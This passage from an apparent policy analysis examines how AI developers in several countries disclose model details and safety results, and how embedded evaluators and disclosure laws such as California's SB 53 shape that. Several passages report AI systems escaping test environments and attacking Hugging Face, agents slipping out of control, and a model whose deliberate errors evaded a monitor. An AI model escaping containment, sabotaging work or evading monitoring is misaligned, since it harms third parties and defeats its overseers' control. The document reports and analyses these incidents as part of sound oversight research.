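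BharatGen, a university consortium with government funding, makes much smaller models. A minister launched its work in 2025 as India's first home-grown multimodal model for Indian languages. The technical paper on one of its models, Param-1, describes a text model with 2.9 billion parameters and reports that a quarter of the training text was in Hindi. Testing a model that small for dangerous capabilities would probably have revealed little.

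In the United Arab Emirates, the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute introduced Falcon 180B in September 2023 as the "World's Most Powerful Open LLM". It disclosed that it had trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GPUs, and it had already published a large sample of its web data. It released the full technical paper almost three months after the announcement. On the model page, the institute warned of stereotypes and biases and told users to assess the risks themselves.

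A university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, in September 2025. Its developers presented its small size as a record, claiming that with 32 billion parameters it matched far larger models at reasoning. They named Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the base model and published results from tests of refusals and jailbreaks. They also named their training datasets, and researchers at ETH Zurich used this information to dispute the claim. The researchers found 87 of the 173 questions from one mathematics test in the training data, and criticized the comparison with rivals as unfair. The claim would have been much harder to dispute if the developers had not disclosed the data. The university has since trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model and opened the data and training history to inspection.

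In November 2025, the Russian bank Sber released a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. It was Russia's largest open-weight model, and Sber emphasized that it had trained the model from scratch. Sber's fullest account of the training is a long Russian-language post on the technology site Habr, which covers the data, architecture and benchmark scores. People who don't read Russian have to use a translation or the shorter model page.

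Mistral is a private company, but President Macron has publicly urged people to download its chatbot. In December 2025, Mistral introduced Mistral Large 3 as "one of the best permissive open weight models in the world". The announcement gives the model's parameter counts (675 billion total, 41 billion active) and the number of GPUs used to train it (3,000). It doesn't give the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't estimate the compute, and it includes no safety results. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and its low transparency score in 2025 is consistent with these omissions.

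### Apertus, a record for openness

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. They called it Switzerland's "first large-scale, open, multilingual language model" and wanted it to stand out for openness. It had 70 billion parameters, which was not especially large, and they didn't claim it led the world.

Apertus's developers disclosed nearly everything on the checklist about how they built the model. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the 15 trillion tokens of training text. They also reported that training took about $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Outsiders can search the training text, which they can't do with any of the American or Chinese models in the earlier tables.

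The openness extends to safety, but there is less safety work to disclose. The technical report, available at launch, includes results on toxic text, bias and compliance with harmful requests. It doesn't include tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Outsiders could run such tests themselves, and with Apertus they could even trace a dangerous answer back to the text it came from. But someone still has to run the tests, even when all the data is public.

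### The same gaps across countries

The table lists one release from each country. The compute figures for South Korea and India are estimates, and a dash means there is no finding either way.

| Checklist item | South Korea: A.X K2 | Japan: Rakuten AI 3.0 | India: Sarvam 105B | UAE: K2 Think | Russia: GigaChat Ultra Preview | France: Mistral Large 3 | Switzerland: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
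| 1. Parameters, in billions (total / active) | 688 / 33 | About 700 / – | 105 / 10 | 32 (dense) | 702 / 36 | 675 / 41 | 70 (dense) |
| 2. Training compute (operations) | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | – | $7 \times 10^{23}$ | – | – | Number of GPUs only | $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3. Training data | Main public datasets named | Broad description | Broad description | Datasets named | Broad description | – | Open to reconstruction |
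| 4. Base model | Own model | Not named at launch | Own model | Named (Qwen2.5) | Own model | Own model | Own model |
| 5. Capability scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Evaluation settings | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| 7. Dangerous-capability results | No, jailbreak tests only | – | – | No, refusal and jailbreak tests only | – | None in the announcement | No, refusal and bias tests only |
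| 8. Outside testing | State tests of the contest models, in a combined score | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 9. Safeguards | Safety training described | – | Safety training described | – | – | – | Safety training described |
| 10. Safety results by launch | In the technical report | – | – | Yes, limited | – | None in the announcement | Yes, limited |

Every developer published capability scores, but the table records no disclosures about dangerous capabilities and almost none about outside testing. Developers varied much more in what they disclosed about how they built their models. Rakuten did not identify its base model, while Apertus was released with its complete training recipe.

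Small teams account for some of this. SK Telecom credits 43 people in the A.X K2 report, with groups for the model, the data, the computing infrastructure, and business and compliance, but none for safety. A proper trial of whether a model helps novices with biology needs specialists, volunteers and a lot of money, and a team like this may have none of them. But the team ran or collected 19 capability benchmarks for its main comparison. Some multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge are free to download, and adding one would have taken modest extra work.

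These models are also weaker than the leaders. In August, the four Korean finalists scored between 31 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 65.7 in OpenAI's September table (possibly on a slightly different version of the index). The gap is a reason to expect less danger from them, but they could still be dangerous. A.X K2 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the same as OpenAI's experimental model. It also scored 85.6% on GPQA Diamond, higher than Claude Opus 4 at its launch, when Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. General science scores don't measure that kind of help, so A.X K2 may be harmless in this respect, but its developers' published results don't show whether it is.

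Prestige explains the missing base model in Japan better than either of these. Rakuten knew which base model it had used, and naming it would have undermined its claim to a national record. Prestige is a weaker explanation for the missing danger tests. Apertus's developers sought recognition for openness, so they had good reason to publish any test results they had, yet they omitted the same tests as developers who advertised size. A lack of money, expertise or demand seems more likely in their case. South Korea's ministry could change the demand directly because it decides how its contest is scored, and so far it has allotted safety a few points out of a hundred.

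## When does competition make labs publish more about safety?

Unlike the teams in South Korea's contest, American labs have no ministry scoring them, but they do compete for customers, recruits and officials' goodwill. A detailed safety report might help a lab win any of these. Once one lab publishes a good report, people may also start asking its rivals for theirs.

Anthropic calls competition on safety a "race to the top". *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists it among the company's values and describes a market in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. When it released the third version in February, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, which might then become industry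 standards or inform laws.

Awkwardly, the argument also gives Anthropic a reason to keep its models near the front of the capability race, because rivals are unlikely to copy a lab that customers ignore.

### What rivals copied

Rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework, with OpenAI publishing its own in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to follow, which is slow if labs are racing to match each other.

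Anthropic supplied a template for safety frameworks, but governments probably deserve some of the credit for other labs publishing theirs. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write such policies, and Meta published its own days before the deadline the companies had agreed to there.

A framework is also only a policy. Labs copying each other's reports of results would be stronger evidence for the race to the top. The long system cards of 2026 may be an example. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, and Google's safety reports have grown a great deal since early 2025. However, the models also became more dangerous over this period, so labs had more to report.

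In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a new document, the Risk Report, which it promised to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one release, a Risk Report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain why it went ahead. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other leading company did this in a structured way. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first report and offered useful criticism. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it published both its original review and an updated one.

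In the same policy revision, Anthropic dropped language implying that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It argued that it would fall behind less careful competitors if it paused alone. Williams and Freund worry that other labs will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The old promise had also given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because the company would then have to add very costly safeguards or even pause. Removing that requirement may make the reports more honest, though it also makes a bad result less consequential. Anthropic added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. This makes the race to the top part of company policy, but the promise covers only safeguards, not what the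 company publishes about them.

### Assessors inside the labs

Rivals moved much faster in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

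On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

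The two companies also faced pressures other than rivalry. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman made his promise after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Both companies had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for giving outside testers access earlier in development. They have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier.

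OpenAI copied the idea but gave outside assessors less access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

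OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which helps readers interpret the gaps. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that lasts only six weeks and examines how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

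METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report from inside Anthropic, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators were free to publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had said in October that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, citing compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions, which means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

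METR used its access to check one of Anthropic's public claims. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a large speedup from AI, but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

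The numbers barely differ, but two matters because Anthropic's February policy set the threshold for automated research at AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was more confident of being below two than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

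Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it works from a research center that also hosts lab employees, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR disclosed the first two facts. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it free use of their models. Its public disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold is some evidence of independence, but doesn't answer an objection Cotra (2026) had raised in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argued that the science of these risks is too young for outsiders to rely on anyone's private judgment, so the evidence itself should be public.

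Labs do not always redact heavily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The participation of four competitors is some of the best evidence for the race to the top. But the practice is not universal. METR assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025 without any involvement from the developers.

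### What customers and rankings reward

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon in this group. Their scores average 68 out of 100, while the other nine companies average about 29. Business customers may need to know where a model's data came from before their lawyers will approve the model, so a company that tells them has an advantage.

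Amazon complicates the explanation. It is the only one of the four that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and it scored about the same as Google. Selling to businesses may encourage disclosure mainly when a company isn't also trying to build the most capable model. Business customers such as banks may also ask about copyright but never about pathogens.

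The index has given companies a score to compete over. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of this openness was temporary. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

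There is less evidence about recruits. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized xAI in 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, so people in the field notice when these reports are missing. It is unknown whether many of them choose an employer on that basis.

### Danger as a kind of record

Some safety disclosures also make a model look impressive, as OpenAI found when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and set records on most of the language benchmarks OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that people could use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and at first released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

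Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it was hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing it. But OpenAI had described the model well enough for two researchers from Brown University to build their own version by August.

Anthropic faced the same accusation after it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

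| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Attacks on widely used software |
| Details of how the developer built it | Parameter count, design and a description of the data | Very few |
| Evidence of danger at launch | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Test scores, working attacks and a long system card |
| What the developer withheld | The larger versions, the training data and the training code | General access, the weights and details of unrepaired flaws |
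| What came next | Full release after nine months | Claude Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards, after two months |

OpenAI explained how it had built GPT-2 but offered little evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic said relatively little about how it had built Mythos but gave more evidence of the danger, which made its warning much easier to test.

In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reports that the system card contains no count of newly discovered flaws. The word "thousands" appears in the card once, and refers to transcripts that Anthropic reviewed. This is a fair complaint. Anthropic had good reason not to describe unfixed flaws, but it could have published totals by severity without helping an attacker.

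In June, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collected the public evidence and separated two abilities. The first is exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos was clearly ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain because their intervals overlap.

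Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. In independent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos was the first model to complete every simulated cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In one simulation, Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all ten.

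The evidence is weaker for the second ability, finding new flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to \$100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a large search with older models might also have found many of these flaws. In curl, a heavily checked software project, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools.

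Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The charge of exaggeration is therefore somewhat convincing for the most quotable claim, about thousands of new flaws, but hardly convincing for the claim about exploits. The lack of visible disasters is weak evidence of exaggeration. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* notes that safeguards may be working, or that most break-ins may still be hidden.

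A true warning can also be good marketing. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, which would have been an expensive way to get attention if it had invented the danger. But it also got some of the world's largest technology companies to try its new model and publish what they thought of it.

### When the safeguards fail

If dangerous abilities impress customers, even a lab that cares only about prestige has a reason to publish results that show them. Those results are then weak evidence of candor. Reports of failed safeguards are better evidence, because a filter that missed an attack doesn't make the lab look good to customers.

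Some system cards pass this test. OpenAI reported in the card for GPT-6 Astra how rarely its monitor caught the model's deliberate errors, and xAI published the rate at which attackers hijacked Grok 4.20. But in its launch announcement, OpenAI put Astra's perfect score for exploiting software flaws near the top and mentioned the monitoring problem without giving the figure.

Some failures also make a model look powerful, as MiniMax M4's escape from its test environment did. OpenAI published a less flattering failure in November 2026, when it released a classifier that helps detect images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in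 the model card.

Nobody would buy a product because of the numbers in OpenAI's card, and publishing them exposes the company to criticism and possibly to lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of these consequences as a major obstacle to disclosure within companies. They hope the card will push the whole field to do better. Other developers of these classifiers don't publish such cards, so only OpenAI's classifier has a publicly known racial gap, and outsiders can't tell whether the others are worse.

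## What do disclosure laws require at launch, and has publication changed?

OpenAI risked a competitive disadvantage when it published the failures of its child-safety classifier, because no competitor had to do the same. A law can remove that disadvantage by making every developer publish. Several governments now have disclosure laws, but these differ widely in what developers must disclose and who can read it.

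| Law | Who must comply | What the public sees | What only regulators see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the largest models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full model report, normally by release | August 2025 |
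| California, SB 53 | Developers using over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above \$500 million in revenue | A safety framework and, by release, a transparency report | Risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers above \$500 million in revenue | A safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
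| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | Critical incidents | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers of AI systems above $10^{26}$ operations | Notices that a service uses AI | Results of risk management | January 2026 |
| China, generative AI rules | Chatbots and similar services for the public | A list of registered services | A safety assessment before launch | August 2023 |

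The Code of Practice gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the EU Act, but those that don't sign it must find another way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three American laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois went furthest and was the first state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

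The maximum fines vary widely. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is \$1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, also requires frontier developers with less revenue to publish a basic report, but sets no fine for those that don't. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about \$20,000.

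Because these laws count training compute and not parameters, a model can hold a size record without triggering any of the extra duties. MiniMax M4 is one example. To pass the California threshold on its main training run, it would have needed

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times (66 \times 10^{9})} \approx 250 \text{ trillion tokens},$$

about seven times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. M4 is therefore very probably below the threshold, despite its escape from its test environment. South Korea's law also misses the country's own record-setter. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with about a sixtieth of the compute that would trigger the safety duties.

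### Four items that no law makes public

The next table matches the laws to the release checklist. California's entries are a reasonable guide to the requirements in New York and Illinois, which modeled their laws on SB 53.

| Checklist item | Made public by | Regulators who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameters | No law | EU |
| 2. Training compute | No law | EU |
| 3. Training data | EU, as a summary; California, under a separate law | EU, China |
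| 4. Base model | EU, in the data summary | EU |
| 5. Capability scores | No law | EU, for the largest models |
| 6. Evaluation settings | No law | EU, for the largest models |
| 7. Dangerous-capability results | California, as a summary; sometimes the EU Code | EU, South Korea |
| 8. Outside testing | California, but only how far outsiders were involved | EU |
| 9. Safeguards | California, partly through the framework | EU, South Korea |
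| 10. Safety results by launch | California | EU |

Labs publish capability scores even without a legal requirement, because the scores establish the record. The other three items matter more. Leaving out training compute is odd, because American and European regulators use it to decide who must comply. If a developer keeps the figure secret, outsiders can't check whether the law covers its model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, which it must start doing by January 2027.

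In the EU's template for the data summary, developers list the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most text and any earlier model they built on. But they give the amount of data only in broad bands, and the top band for text begins at 10 trillion tokens. For a model in that band, even a reader who knew the number of active parameters could work out only a minimum for the training compute.

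SB 53 requires "summaries" of dangerous-capability assessments and their results. A developer could probably comply with a few sentences and no scores. OpenAI went well beyond this by reporting its virology result for GPT-6 Astra with a score and a threshold.

The redaction rule lets a developer remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The description lets readers distinguish a withheld result from a test that the company never ran.

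### Before and after public release

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at the same time as deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law has no exception for experimental or limited releases, which was Google's justification for publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late. The requirement also applies when the company has a stronger model, which was OpenAI's reason for not writing a card for GPT-4.1.

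Gemini 4 Carbon may be a test of this. If Google used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train it and gave it to customers on October 28, a report was due that day, not on November 10, when Carbon became widely available. But Google hasn't published Carbon's training compute, and it may have published the required summaries somewhere other than its list of model cards.

SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, and it lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. OpenAI could presumably argue that a "Pro" version is not a modification.

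Most duties in the other countries also begin when a company offers a model to outsiders. China's rules exclude organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. South Korea's law applies to companies that provide AI to others, so it also seems to exclude models used only internally. The EU Act mainly covers models on the European market, but a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach $10^{25}$ operations, so this duty can begin during training. Signatories of the Code also agree to assess risks during development.

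California covers internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must address it, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests. So when a lab announces a theorem from an unreleased model, no American law requires it to tell the public anything about that model's dangers. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a new ability closer to when the lab notices it.

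### The attack that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. The models took more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), and OpenAI learned that they were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of this triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI made the attack public itself.

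The gap comes from how the law defines a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over \$1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
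- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behavior that a test was designed to bring out doesn't count.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests the damage reached a billion dollars. OpenAI's lawyers might have had to think harder about the fourth kind, because a hacking test is not obviously a test of deception.

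State officials have turned to older laws. In August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also asked it to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could run them safely. Such tests produce many of the dangerous-capability results in system cards, so a long halt would leave OpenAI with fewer such results to publish.

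California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If SB 53 had required full reports on such incidents, the state would have had less need for subpoenas.

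State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, thinks the narrower law was a mistake (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The earliest public accusation under SB 53 concerned a record-setting model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released it in early February 2026 with benchmark scores well above those of earlier coding models, including Anthropic's. Sam Altman said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

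Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at the "high" level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the framework and didn't find it ambiguous. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in the model, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had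 already ranked first in the world on a measure of autonomous work.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's admission of ambiguity gives it limited protection, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by changing its framework, which the law allows if the company publishes its reason within 30 days.

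The Midas Project would have had little to compare without the published framework and system card. But a law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. When it weakened that policy in February, it blamed competition, not the law.

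### Did labs publish more after January 2026?

Launch-day reporting looks better in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, three prominent cards came out weeks late and GPT-4.1 never got one. In 2026, the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra and Claude Fable 5 all came out with the models.

SB 53 is only one possible cause of more punctual publication. The 2025 cases are well known because they were failures, but Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4 on time that May. Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53 but before it took effect. The EU Act's duties for new models had begun in August, and British lawmakers had recently criticized Google. Any of these could have made Google more punctual.

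Disclosure has changed less for items that no law requires labs to make public. None of the five American companies published a parameter count or total training compute in the release documents compared earlier. This is consistent with the laws working only where they apply, but also with labs protecting the same secrets as before. SB 53 may most affect companies that would otherwise have published nothing, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the law.

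European enforcement provides little evidence so far. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, and four months is a short time to request documents, evaluate a model and decide on a penalty.

It is also unclear whether the Code of Practice has made companies more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but signing was voluntary, and companies that already published a lot had less to lose by signing. The Code also had little time to affect the scores, because it came out in July 2025 and the researchers finished scoring before the end of October. The scores of two signatories, IBM and Mistral, moved sharply in opposite directions from the year before. Most of the signatories' advantage came from information about how people may use the models, such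 as usage policies, while much of what the Code requires goes privately to the AI Office. A better test would use the same questions to score companies before and after they signed, and compare the change with that of similar companies that didn't sign.

### The case against compulsory publication

OpenAI (2025) raised the concern about regulatory burden in a letter on California's plans, asking readers to imagine the Space Race with the state's aerospace companies burdened by rules that slowed innovation. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by sparing smaller companies most of the work and accepting an existing system card as the transparency report. A lab that already writes a 300-page card should have little extra work to do.

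Trade secrets are a stronger objection. In December 2025, xAI sued over California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). A detailed list of sources could save a rival months of work. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it doesn't specify how detailed this must be. That vagueness protects xAI's secrets, but it also lets companies publish almost nothing useful. The trade secret argument is much weaker for safety results, because knowing that a model hid its errors in a test doesn't help a competitor build a similar model.

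Publication can also help people misuse a model, for instance by explaining which questions got past its filters. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason. A reader commenting on Transformer's article warned that compulsory disclosure might lead labs to hide their models. Laws that apply mainly at release give labs a reason to keep their strongest models internal, although labs that do so give up the revenue from selling them.

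Then there is box-ticking. A fine makes silence more expensive, and the disclosure model from earlier shows the effect. Let $F$ be the expected fine for publishing nothing, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The quality below which labs stay silent becomes

$$t = \frac{2(c - F)}{w}.$$

With the invented values used earlier (a publication cost $c$ of 0.2 and a weight on safety $w$ of 0.5), an expected fine of 0.1 cuts the share of silent labs from 80% to 40%. But the fine does nothing to stop a lab from running an easy test and publishing the reassuring result.

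OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how little a compliant report might tell a reader. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). SB 53 requires the company to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to confirm that the safeguards work, or the company to delay a release until they do.

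Wildeford replies that disclosure was meant only to give others enough information to check companies' claims, not to tell companies what to do. Illinois will add professional audits, but the first are more than a year away, and by then the labs will have replaced every model they sell now.

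## Is the race for records the cause of the omissions?

A disclosure law works the same way whatever a lab's reason for omitting safety details. But the reason matters to anyone who hopes that labs would publish more if records brought less prestige. They are assuming that the same lab, launching the same model, would have published more safety detail if a record had mattered less.

Let $S(r)$ be the amount of safety detail a lab publishes with a model when a record is worth $r$ to it. The claim is that

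$$S(\text{low } r) > S(\text{high } r).$$

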